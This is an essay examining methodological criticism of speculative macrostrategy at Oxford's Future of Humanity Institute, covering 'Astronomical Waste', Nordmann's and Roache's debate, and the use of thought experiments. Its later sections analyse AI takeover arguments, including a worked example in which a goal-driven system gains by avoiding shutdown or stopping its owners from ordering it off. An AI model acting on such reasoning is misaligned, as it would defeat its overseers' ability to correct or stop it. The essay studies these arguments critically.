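# Methodological Criticism of Speculative Macrostrategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

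## What macrostrategy is and how it reaches conclusions

Macrostrategy is research into the very long-run future of humanity and what people alive today can do about it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Oxford institute's closing report, gives two definitions. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who pioneered macrostrategy, defines it as the study of how present-day actions may be linked to "long-term outcomes for humanity", which is a question of cause and effect over very long periods. Anders Sandberg, his long-time colleague at the institute, prefers to describe it as finding out which "crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" in humanity's future, meaning facts that would change the plan once noticed.

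The hypotheses in the field are very general. *Macrostrategy*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists several. One holds that people now live at an unusually influential moment in history. Another holds that, unless civilisation collapses, someone will eventually develop every useful technology that is possible. A third, the vulnerable world hypothesis, holds that at some level of technology almost any civilisation will be devastated unless it has the right kind of global coordination. These are claims about civilisations in general, but researchers can observe only one technological civilisation, partway through its history.

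### The institute and its founding assumption

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and at its peak, just before the pandemic, about 40 staff. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was among the first hires, as was Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, joined in 2011. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Ough (2025) contrasts how the senior researchers thought: Bostrom sorted nebulous ideas into categories, Ord quantified, and Drexler began from a blueprint. Bostrom told Ough that he had looked for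 people who could work where no clear methodology yet existed.

According to Sandberg, FHI was based on the assumptions that researchers could investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and that the results could be relevant to real decisions. He adds that a major part of the institute's work was finding out how far these assumptions were true and useful. So macrostrategy's practitioners had themselves asked the question that its critics raise, and they treated the founding assumptions more as working hypotheses than as settled beliefs.

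Much of FHI's work falls outside the dispute, including ordinary empirical research such as surveying AI researchers about their expectations and estimating how well government measures had worked against COVID-19. The objections concern the armchair method, which means reaching conclusions about the world mainly by reflection, argument and imagined cases, with little new observation. The method is still in use, though the institute has closed. In *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, and names Forethought, a small Oxford nonprofit, as the clearest example of an organisation devoted to it.

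### The working methods

Sandberg reports that much of FHI's macrostrategy consisted of searching for crucial considerations. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn a plan rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, illustrates this with a hiker who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker makes small improvements, such as taking a slightly better bearing or carrying a little less water, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may now point anywhere, so the work on the bearing is worthless.

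Bostrom gives a tighter definition of a crucial consideration for a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being. It is a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate would leave each of 50 million people £100 better off. The vote then has an expected value of £500 to the public, although it will almost certainly change nothing. Expected value lets a researcher compare a likely small benefit with an unlikely huge one, as most macrostrategic arguments need to do.

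Another of Bostrom's examples shows how far this reasoning can lead from common sense. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The secretary may have made the world worse in expectation if the main effect of a more efficient department is slightly faster progress in AI, and if faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an act helps or harms, and he warns in the same lecture that further considerations may keep reversing the conclusion, with no obvious last step.

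FHI researchers often used estimates that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand to reach qualitative conclusions, such as "this matters more than that". Sandberg defends the practice by arguing that if one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than another, even large uncertainty will not change their order. If A seems ten million times bigger than B, for example, A is still much bigger after a thousandfold error. This argument holds for errors in the estimated sizes of A and B, but it doesn't help if A was the wrong thing to measure.

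The estimates about machines that nobody has built come from exploratory engineering, which Drexler pioneered. The engineer starts from established physics and design principles and works out what a device could do if someone made it. The answer is a lower bound, since later engineers might do better, and it doesn't establish whether anyone will ever build the device or want to. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, another FHI researcher, used this approach to ask how fast a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They concluded that earlier work may have understated the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens.

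Macrostrategy also uses thought experiments to separate things that people assume go together. In Bostrom's best-known one, someone gives a powerful AI system the task of raising a paperclip factory's output. Bostrom reasoned that if the system could improve itself in pursuit of that goal, it would end up turning the Earth, and then increasingly large regions of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody expects this particular disaster, but the example separates intelligence from good sense about goals, leaving the reader to work out what would guarantee that a system had both.

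### "Astronomical Waste", step by step

In *Astronomical Waste*, published before the institute was founded, Bostrom (2003) uses these methods together to ask what humanity loses for every year it delays settling the nearby universe.

He begins with a count. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which our own belongs, holds roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. One speculative design, which presupposes advanced nanotechnology, would draw 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If a computer can run a mind, the supercluster could sustain

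10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

human lives at once. At about a century per life, each century of delay forfeits some 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second. For readers who doubt that computers can house minds, Bostrom runs the sum again with ten billion biological people around each star. The total falls to 10<sup>23</sup>, and the loss to a little over 10<sup>13</sup> lives a second. His two totals differ by a factor of a million billion, and this does not trouble him, because his argument needs only that both are huge.

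The argument also assumes that the lives would be worth living, that value adds up across people, so one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too, and that a good is worth no less merely because it lies in the future. Bostrom notes that the last two premises can be loosened somewhat. If all three premises hold, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else, since bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could save.

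However, humanity might never settle the stars, because it might first fall victim to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people alive today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

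He does not show the sum, but it is short. Let *T* be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, *p* the chance that settlement ever happens, and *v* the value produced in each year of it. The expected value is *pvT*. A policy that raises *p* by 0.01 and costs *d* years of delay breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*) = *pvT*, which gives *d* = 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, *d* is at least one hundredth of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, *d* is at least ten million years, and if *p* is also one half, *d* is nearly twenty million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by one in a hundred million. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to put safety before speed, and simplifies the maxim "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!".

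The value per year, *v*, has dropped out of the result. Safety ranks above speed because the future is long and its value is not discounted, not because of the stars, the computers and the 10<sup>38</sup> lives that readers remember. Those do matter for the claim that the cosmic future outweighs ordinary charity. If future value is discounted by just 1% a year, with *p* at one half, the same percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about two years instead of twenty million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, so this does not refute the argument, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on a premise about value that no astronomical estimate could support.

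The conclusion is also conditional. If an action has even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement, that effect outweighs its effect on the date. The paper does not identify which actions have such an effect, or whether a given treaty or research programme would raise or lower *p*.

Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway counts, and lives that never begin are no loss. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a disaster that he places in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, both safety and speed become urgent, because people die of old age while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models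 the best date for AI far beyond human ability from the standpoint of existing people, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. An opening note leaves the perspective of minimising existential risk for future work, so this paper does not retract the older one.

By 2014 Bostrom had softened "maxipok", the advice to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, to a rule of thumb at best. It could fail, for instance, if lowering the risk of extinction raised the risk of something worse. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the central concept of existential catastrophe means and asks, among other things, whether it should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value.

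"Astronomical Waste" became a founding text for longtermism. *Longtermism* (MacAskill 2019), in a definition added in 2021, describes this as the view that changing the long-run future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". The strong form holds that it is the key moral priority. People can study the long-run future without holding either view, but longtermism is the usual reason for thinking the study urgent.

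### Wrong values, false conclusions, weak methods

Critics of FHI have made very different complaints, often together, and Ough's chapter includes examples of each kind. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, attacks the values, and sees a hateful form of eugenics behind the movement. Seth Baum, of the think tank GCRI, doubts a conclusion, because AI seems to him to be heading towards many systems rather than the single runaway agent of the paperclip story. Carla Cremer, once a research scholar at FHI, says that much of the research was of low quality. She thinks it is a mistake to sort existential risk into separate categories such as AI and pandemics, because the same actors and institutions raise the danger across the whole system.

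One of these complaints can be right when another is wrong. Someone who cares only about existing people can reject the values of "Astronomical Waste" and keep its way of arguing, as Bostrom's own 2026 paper does. A reasonable method can produce a false forecast; Baum thinks it a little harsh to call the runaway agent a mistake, given how little AI existed when Bostrom described it. A bad method can also reach a true conclusion by luck. The methodological complaint is that arguments of this type give too little reason to believe their conclusions or act on them, whether or not the conclusions are true. It concerns the values only where a step in the reasoning depends on them, as ranking safety over speed depends on not discounting the future.

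Supporters concede part of this. 80,000 Hours recommends the work but warns would-be researchers that the systems and political dynamics they will theorise about often do not exist yet, so they will have trouble checking whether their conclusions match reality.

Critics raise five objections to the method. Research on technologies that nobody has built may draw attention away from existing ones and lead people to mistake a chain of conditional claims for a forecast. Few observations could show conjectures about the far future to be wrong, so researchers have little chance to learn from their errors. A long argument is much less certain than any one of its steps, and when it concludes that an enormous loss has a tiny probability, a mistake in the reasoning may be more likely than the loss. A small group with similar training and convictions can miss what researchers in other disciplines know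 and can mistake agreement among its members for evidence. Advice addressed to humanity tends to overlook the governments, companies and other bodies that would have to carry it out, and the harm they might do in the process.

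## Whether imagined technologies deserve attention now

In March 2006 Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science from Darmstadt, spoke at an Oxford forum on technologies for extending life and enhancing human beings. The host was the James Martin Institute, named after FHI's first funder. His talk grew into *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), the most prominent attack on speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. Nordmann wrote mainly about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and about the hope that it would free people from the limits of their bodies and minds. But he took some of his examples from FHI researchers, and his complaint applies to any field whose researchers ask people to act now because of machines that nobody has built.

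### How an "if" disappears

Nordmann criticises a type of sentence whose first half supposes that some technology is possible and whose second half names a consequence that needs attention now. One example is that if molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom) becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies. In such sentences, Nordmann writes, "an imagined future overwhelms the present", because a technology that is merely conceivable at the start has become something people must prepare for by the end.

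Nordmann takes life extension as an example. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepts this as a true statement about a hypothetical situation, but rejects a shortened version, on which anyone who doubts that research can soon bring immortality is already complicit in murder. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". "If P, then Q" establishes Q only if P is true, and nobody has shown that it is. Nobody he quotes goes quite as far as that accusation of complicity. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, says only that he sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

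Nordmann uses global warming as an example of how to address concerns about the future properly. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

### Nordmann's three charges

The charge of sleight of hand concerns techniques, such as extending a growth curve, that make a missing P seem present. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces recorded that such systems could process 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and that at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. Two measurements cannot support that date, even though the systems have since improved. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have reached 150 words a minute by about 2013, but if it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year,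 they would have managed fewer than 25 letters a minute in 2020.

Nordmann also accuses FHI of shifting the burden of proof. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord asked people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would prefer to lower it. Those who reject both changes seem to believe that the present level is the best one, and unless they can give a reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect them of a bias towards the status quo. Nordmann objects that people who want the public to prepare for something normally have to produce evidence that it is coming, whereas here those who decline to prepare must prove themselves free of bias. His objection is only partly fair, because the test is about whether enhancement would be good, which a person can judge without a forecast. But he is right that this judgment gives no one a reason to spend time on enhancement without a forecast that it is coming.

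Nordmann also quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann reads this as moving from "we cannot be certain" to "both are equally likely". Bostrom draws the weaker conclusion that it is important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. He does not say how much consideration it should get, which is the point in dispute.

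A simpler charge is that speculation wastes ethical concern. Nordmann regards this concern as a scarce resource, so attention to incredible futures takes time from real developments. While ethicists debated machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already changing patients' movements and moods by switching on implanted electrodes.

The charge of unintelligibility is the most fundamental objection, but it applies to the fewest claims. Nordmann holds that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than what they are, so they have no standpoint from which to call a redesigned humanity better. He finds it unintelligible to suggest that the species would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. Enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a set of functions, each of which can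 become faster or stronger. Nordmann only sketches his argument. Even if it succeeds, people can ask whether a catastrophe might kill everybody without picturing a higher kind of human being. The argument is relevant to the computer-housed minds in "Astronomical Waste", but not to Bostrom's alternative count of biological people.

Nordmann would let philosophers keep inventing improbable cases, so long as nobody mistakes them for foresight. He wants them to stop asking what the future will bring and ask instead why anyone should now accept a particular promise about it. They can begin with the visions researchers use to justify work that is already funded.

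### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at FHI, answered in 2008 with "Ethics, Speculation, and Values". She argued that excluding scenarios that seem too speculative from ethical debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction, and thought ethicists and scientists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, even if that leads them to issues that are neither current nor likely. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for it even when it will probably never happen.

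Her point about guidance has a good deal of support. Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology, observes that during basic research nobody may know what devices will result, so reflection on their consequences may be wholly speculative. Yet this is when people can most easily change a technology's course. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 description. If ethicists wait for reliable knowledge, much of their advice will come too late.

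Roache answers only the charge of waste. She sets aside the problem of unintelligibility, which she says arguably does not exist, and the complaint that speculative ethics makes remote scenarios look more probable than anyone has reason to believe. She says neither is by itself a compelling case against speculation. Omitting unintelligibility does little to weaken her argument, since most speculation about risk does not depend on it, but omitting the complaint about inflated probabilities is a more serious gap because her own test requires probabilities.

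Suppose a remote disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as some present problem, and has a one in ten thousand chance of happening. Its expected harm is a tenth of the present problem's, so if effort would help equally in both cases, the present problem should come first. Now suppose that constant talk of the disaster leads people to treat the chance as one in a hundred. The disaster then seems ten times as important as the present problem. Roache could fairly reply that the remedy for an inflated probability is a better estimate, which banning the subject would not provide. But then ethicists need a way to judge how well supported an imagined future is, and the instruction to maximise value does not include one.

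### Judging a future by what supports it now

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers, and Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, thought that the ethics had now run ahead. They granted that ethics has to involve some speculation. But one collection's editors had suggested that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than meeting a disruptive technology unprepared, and Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the value of what the same people could have done instead. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts while largely neglecting the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

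They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of it, because serious debate about a technology makes its promise more credible. They proposed discussing the quality of such promises, which hardly any institution had reason to check, and asking about particular products, such as antibacterial surfaces, instead of "nanotechnology" in general.

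Because the future itself cannot be inspected, Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, proposed in 2010 examining what people say about it today. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald*, an explanation of his approach, describes such statements as compounds of knowledge and assumptions, in which values and desires also play a role. It is too early to ask whether a statement about the future will come true, but readers can ask why its author selected that knowledge and those assumptions, and whether together they make it plausible. Grunwald calls this the statement's validity.

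He sorts the ingredients of an imagined future by how well they are supported. Some are established knowledge. Others are estimates that present knowledge makes reasonable but does not prove, such as a population forecast. Others assume continuity, for instance that governments and markets will keep working roughly as they do now. The rest are assumptions its author made only because the picture needs them. The assessor separates these ingredients and finds out how much of the conclusion rests on the weaker ones.

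"Astronomical Waste" combines inputs that are quite easy to separate. The number of stars in the supercluster is an estimate from astronomy. The computing power per star comes from a design that is compatible with known physics, which is far from showing that anyone could build it. The paper also assumes that a computer can house a mind and that some future civilisation would be willing to settle a whole supercluster. Bostrom's smaller estimate, which counts biological humans, requires only the assumption about settlement. An assessor would report that the large figures come mostly from the inputs with the least support, but would not call either number false. They would also report that the preference for safety over speed depends on hardly any of these inputs.

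In a later chapter, Grunwald accepts reflection on speculative elements, provided that someone clarifies what kind of knowledge supports them, but he says it can never count as applied ethics. He assigns it to an "explorative philosophy", which studies what visions of the future mean, what picture of human beings they contain and how much anyone knows. This lets Roache keep the freedom to speculate and gives Nordmann a barrier between speculation and practical guidance. The compromise fits macrostrategy poorly, because "Minimize existential risk!" is meant as practical guidance.

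Grunwald's barrier may be too high. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defends speculation as preparation for practical work, since it can identify questions and clarify concepts before a technology is imminent. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* argues for matching the ethical method to the technology's maturity, which replaces Grunwald's line with a gradual scale. His method also doesn't settle how much attention a subject should get. Assessing how well each part of an imagined future is supported doesn't establish whether that future will happen, or give a probability to multiply by the stakes. Macrostrategic arguments also tend to contain quantified knowledge and long chains of effects, which Grunwald's more recent work on technology assessment lists among the areas where particular problems of knowledge arise.

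### Anticipation without prediction

Supporters of anticipatory governance, which tries to involve scientists and the public in steering a technology while it is still taking shape, answer Nordmann differently. They say he has confused thinking about the future with predicting it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes four activities: predicting what will probably happen, planning towards a desired future or away from a feared one, exploring several possible futures side by side, and studying the visions already in circulation to see whose assumptions and interests they carry.

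Urueña also restates the if-and-then sentence to show where the error occurs. A technology X leads to a situation Y, which raises an issue A, and the ethicist goes wrong by treating Y as a fact when moving on to A. This can happen even when Y is well supported, because a sound forecast may still leave out choices that could lead to a different outcome. But the error lies in how people predict, and those who compare several futures can avoid it. Nordmann had argued in 2014 that responsible innovation does not need anticipation at all. Urueña replies that Nordmann defined anticipation too narrowly and went on to recommend several practices that others call anticipation.

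Urueña seems to be right about the word itself. But the defence fits a scenario workshop much better than macrostrategy, because anyone who ranks one danger above another and tells people to act on the ranking is predicting and planning.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes that such work look no further than the "technological horizon", which encloses the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present technology and society. Within it, ethicists should ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if a plausible extension of today's systems gained a certain ability, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. Lazar thinks this work is especially useful when progress is fast, products can quickly follow discoveries, the possible outcomes differ greatly, and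 somebody has the means to influence them. In Lazar's view, ethicists had little power over the design of nanotechnology, but AI developers can build safeguards into their systems.

Lazar largely agrees with the sceptics about technologies beyond the horizon, for which he says anticipatory ethics is probably a bad strategy in general. Reasonable experts disagree about whether AI that transforms every sector of society lies within that horizon. Lazar thinks it does, expecting such AI to resemble existing systems and to arrive in a world much like the present one.

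However, judgments about which technologies are credible can change quickly. One of the if-and-then sentences on Nordmann's list proposed changing the criminal law because machines might come to act more independently. Software agents now carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Excluding subjects that did not seem credible in 2007 could have ruled out one that needed attention within twenty years. It would also have ruled out molecular manufacturing, which has not arrived.

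### Whether attention to the future takes attention from the present

The charge of waste assumes that people who write about imagined technologies would otherwise have turned to existing ones such as deep-brain stimulation, but neither of Nordmann's papers measures whether this is so. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a citation analysis of bioethics journals, found that none of the most prominent papers in its enhancement topic dealt with an existing technology. This supports part of Nordmann's description by showing that the debate is lopsided, but it doesn't show that the debate drew writers away from existing technologies.

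Better evidence comes from the dispute over AI, where the argument returned in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the complaint into steps. On one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from real harms. Its defenders must show that the talk caused the increase and that the increase drew effort away from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues think it simpler to explain the investment as a response to ChatGPT, with worry about extinction following. They take more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

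Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three preregistered online experiments. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

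| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

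The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study did not reproduce it, although its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. As intended, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

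This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias and misinformation. It is weaker evidence about competition for scarce resources, because respondents can rate both dangers highly without having to divide a fixed budget between them, as a foundation must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws much the same conclusion, that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators.

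Policy in the autumn of 2023 offers mixed evidence. The British government's AI Safety Summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Neither shows what officials would have done if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

Speculation can also broaden what people notice. In one experiment, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 kinds. In the control group, three kinds made up 79% of the answers. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread, was 2.33 in that group, 2.93 among people who had only the stories, and 3.70 among those who also had an interactive discussion. These values are equivalent to spreading the answers evenly over about five,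 eight and thirteen kinds of harm. But healthcare AI is a very different subject from the settlement of galaxies, and people who name more harms may not do anything about them.

The specialists' own time is scarce, and any hour they spend on the far future is unavailable for hospital monitoring. How much is lost depends on how they would otherwise have spent that hour. So few people work on macrostrategy that their own hours could not leave the rest of applied ethics short of labour. They could cause a shortage only by redirecting other people's money and effort, which a survey of newspaper readers cannot detect.

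## What a thought experiment can establish

Macrostrategists often use imagined cases to test whether a concept or principle is right, prove that something is possible, explain how one thing might cause another, or persuade readers that an event is likely. These uses need very different amounts of support. A story can prove a possibility just by describing something that could happen, but it supports a forecast only if it resembles the real world in the respects that decide the outcome. Much of the argument about Bostrom's paperclip factory comes from treating a story that does one of these things as if it did another.

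### Four uses of an imagined case

An imagined case can test a philosophical theory only if it falls within the theory's scope. Sven Ove Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, points out that one cannot refute a theory of how birds fly by studying butterflies. Similarly, a story about copied or teleported minds can refute an account of personal identity meant to hold for every conceivable conscious being, but not one meant to hold only for humans as they are. Hansson also doubts whether the moral intuitions used to judge such cases are reliable about situations unlike any that people have met. Utilitarians who care about well-being wherever it occurs include minds in computers, so Bostrom may fairly test their view on a supercluster full of them, though it is less clear whether anyone's intuitions about 10<sup>38</sup> lives are reliable.

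A single imagined case can also refute a claim that something is impossible, provided the case is itself possible. In the same way, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

A story that explains a mechanism shows how a cause would produce an effect if nothing interfered. Economists tell such a story when they imagine an island with two traders and two goods. The story helps people understand the mechanism, but they still have to find out whether it operates in the real world and how often something else prevents it.

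Imagining a disaster helps least with estimating its probability. It can identify an event that might deserve a probability, but the number has to come from somewhere else, such as past frequencies, experiments or a well-tested theory. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the problem that analysts of advanced AI cannot list the possible catastrophes, partly because people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. It therefore proposes writing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, and separately estimating their likelihood and damage as an insurer would. The estimates may still be unstable. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a future that is simple to describe in one framework can be complicated in another, so its probability may change a great deal when the analyst changes frameworks. It also argues that averaging over many models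 does not reliably fix this.

Hansson describes a common way of skipping the estimate, which he calls a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be terrible, so nobody should do A. This is occasionally enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and points it at his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop him, since he loses nothing by putting it down. But almost any action could end in disaster, and so could failing to act. A new drug might have lethal side effects, but patients might also die without it. Hansson warns that if only one side has determined campaigners, the public will hear only the possibilities that support that side.

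He gives the example of polywater, a supposed form of water that some people feared in 1969 would convert all other water into itself and end life on Earth. People proposed precautions, but the alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that the substance did not exist. The story itself was coherent, so settling the matter required chemistry.

### Bostrom's two theses about goals

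In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for two theses about the motives of very capable machines. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly skill at choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how common they are.

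According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals, because the intermediate goals are useful for nearly any purpose. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, and preventing changes to one's final goals.

Suppose a system scores one point if a factory meets its production target and nothing otherwise. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and a 20% chance if its owners switch it off and finish the job themselves. Staying on is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, so the system does best to avoid being switched off if doing so loses it fewer than 0.7 points. But if the designers add a penalty of 0.8 points for disobeying an order to stop, the system does better to obey, although it might do better still by preventing anyone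 from giving the order. So an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to stay in operation, without any fear of death or love of power, but whether the system acts on that reason depends on what else the goal contains.

In Bostrom's argument, control is only a means, like staying switched on in the calculation. Some critics miss this. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that there is no reason to believe that software with a predefined goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but the argument does not require that. Grba has a stronger objection, which is that the argument takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted.

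Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in both theses from four directions. One is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, and understanding them is enough to make an agent want to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine could not keep a monstrous goal. Many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom considers possible would then be impossible. Another challenge is that people are intelligent, but few seem to have a fixed final goal from which all their other aims follow.

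### What the paperclip example supports

The paperclip story comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips are a useful example because they seem harmless and stir no strong feelings. If the machine's goal were to win wars, readers would wonder whether the trouble came from the goal's violence. With paperclips, they can see that a harmless-sounding goal gives a powerful system reasons to take things people need.

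The example therefore illustrates orthogonality and explains instrumental convergence. A forecast of catastrophe needs much more. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and a version of it adapted to the paperclip story has at least five premises:

1. People will build a system that can defeat their attempts to control it, perhaps because it has rapidly improved itself.
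2. The system will pursue some goal consistently, over long periods and in unfamiliar situations.
3. The goal will differ from what people wanted, in a way that leaves no room for their survival.
4. The system's reasons to gain resources and resist correction will outweigh its other reasons.
5. Nobody will notice and stop it in time.

The story shows how premise 4 could be true and that premise 3 does not require an evil designer. Bostrom assumes the other three premises. He stipulates that the machine becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which is acceptable in a thought experiment but is no evidence that a real machine would.

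Premise 2 turns a possibility into a forecast. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book, draws attention to the words "could be" in his account. To answer objections to orthogonality, Bostrom supposes that a machine could be programmed with stable final goals that override everything else. That possibility is enough for his answer, because orthogonality is itself a claim about what could exist. Anyone forecasting a catastrophe has to show that machines will have such goals, or at least give a probability, and that requires knowing how developers build and train AI.

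Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the step more openly in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (Yudkowsky 2008) locates the danger in what happens "if you roll up a random AI with a random utility function", a utility function being a precise statement of what an agent values. Even if most possible goals would be fatal to humanity, we can infer little from this about the goals of machines that people have designed, trained and tested, because those goals are not picked at random. Yudkowsky also argues that careless attempts to make a machine benevolent would fail. A machine trained on pictures of smiling people to value happiness, for example, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This is another possibility, and it does not establish how often developers would fail or how badly.

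The problem extends beyond online debates. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the existential risks of AI and found a fragmented literature with many bold, often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

### Physically possible and technically possible

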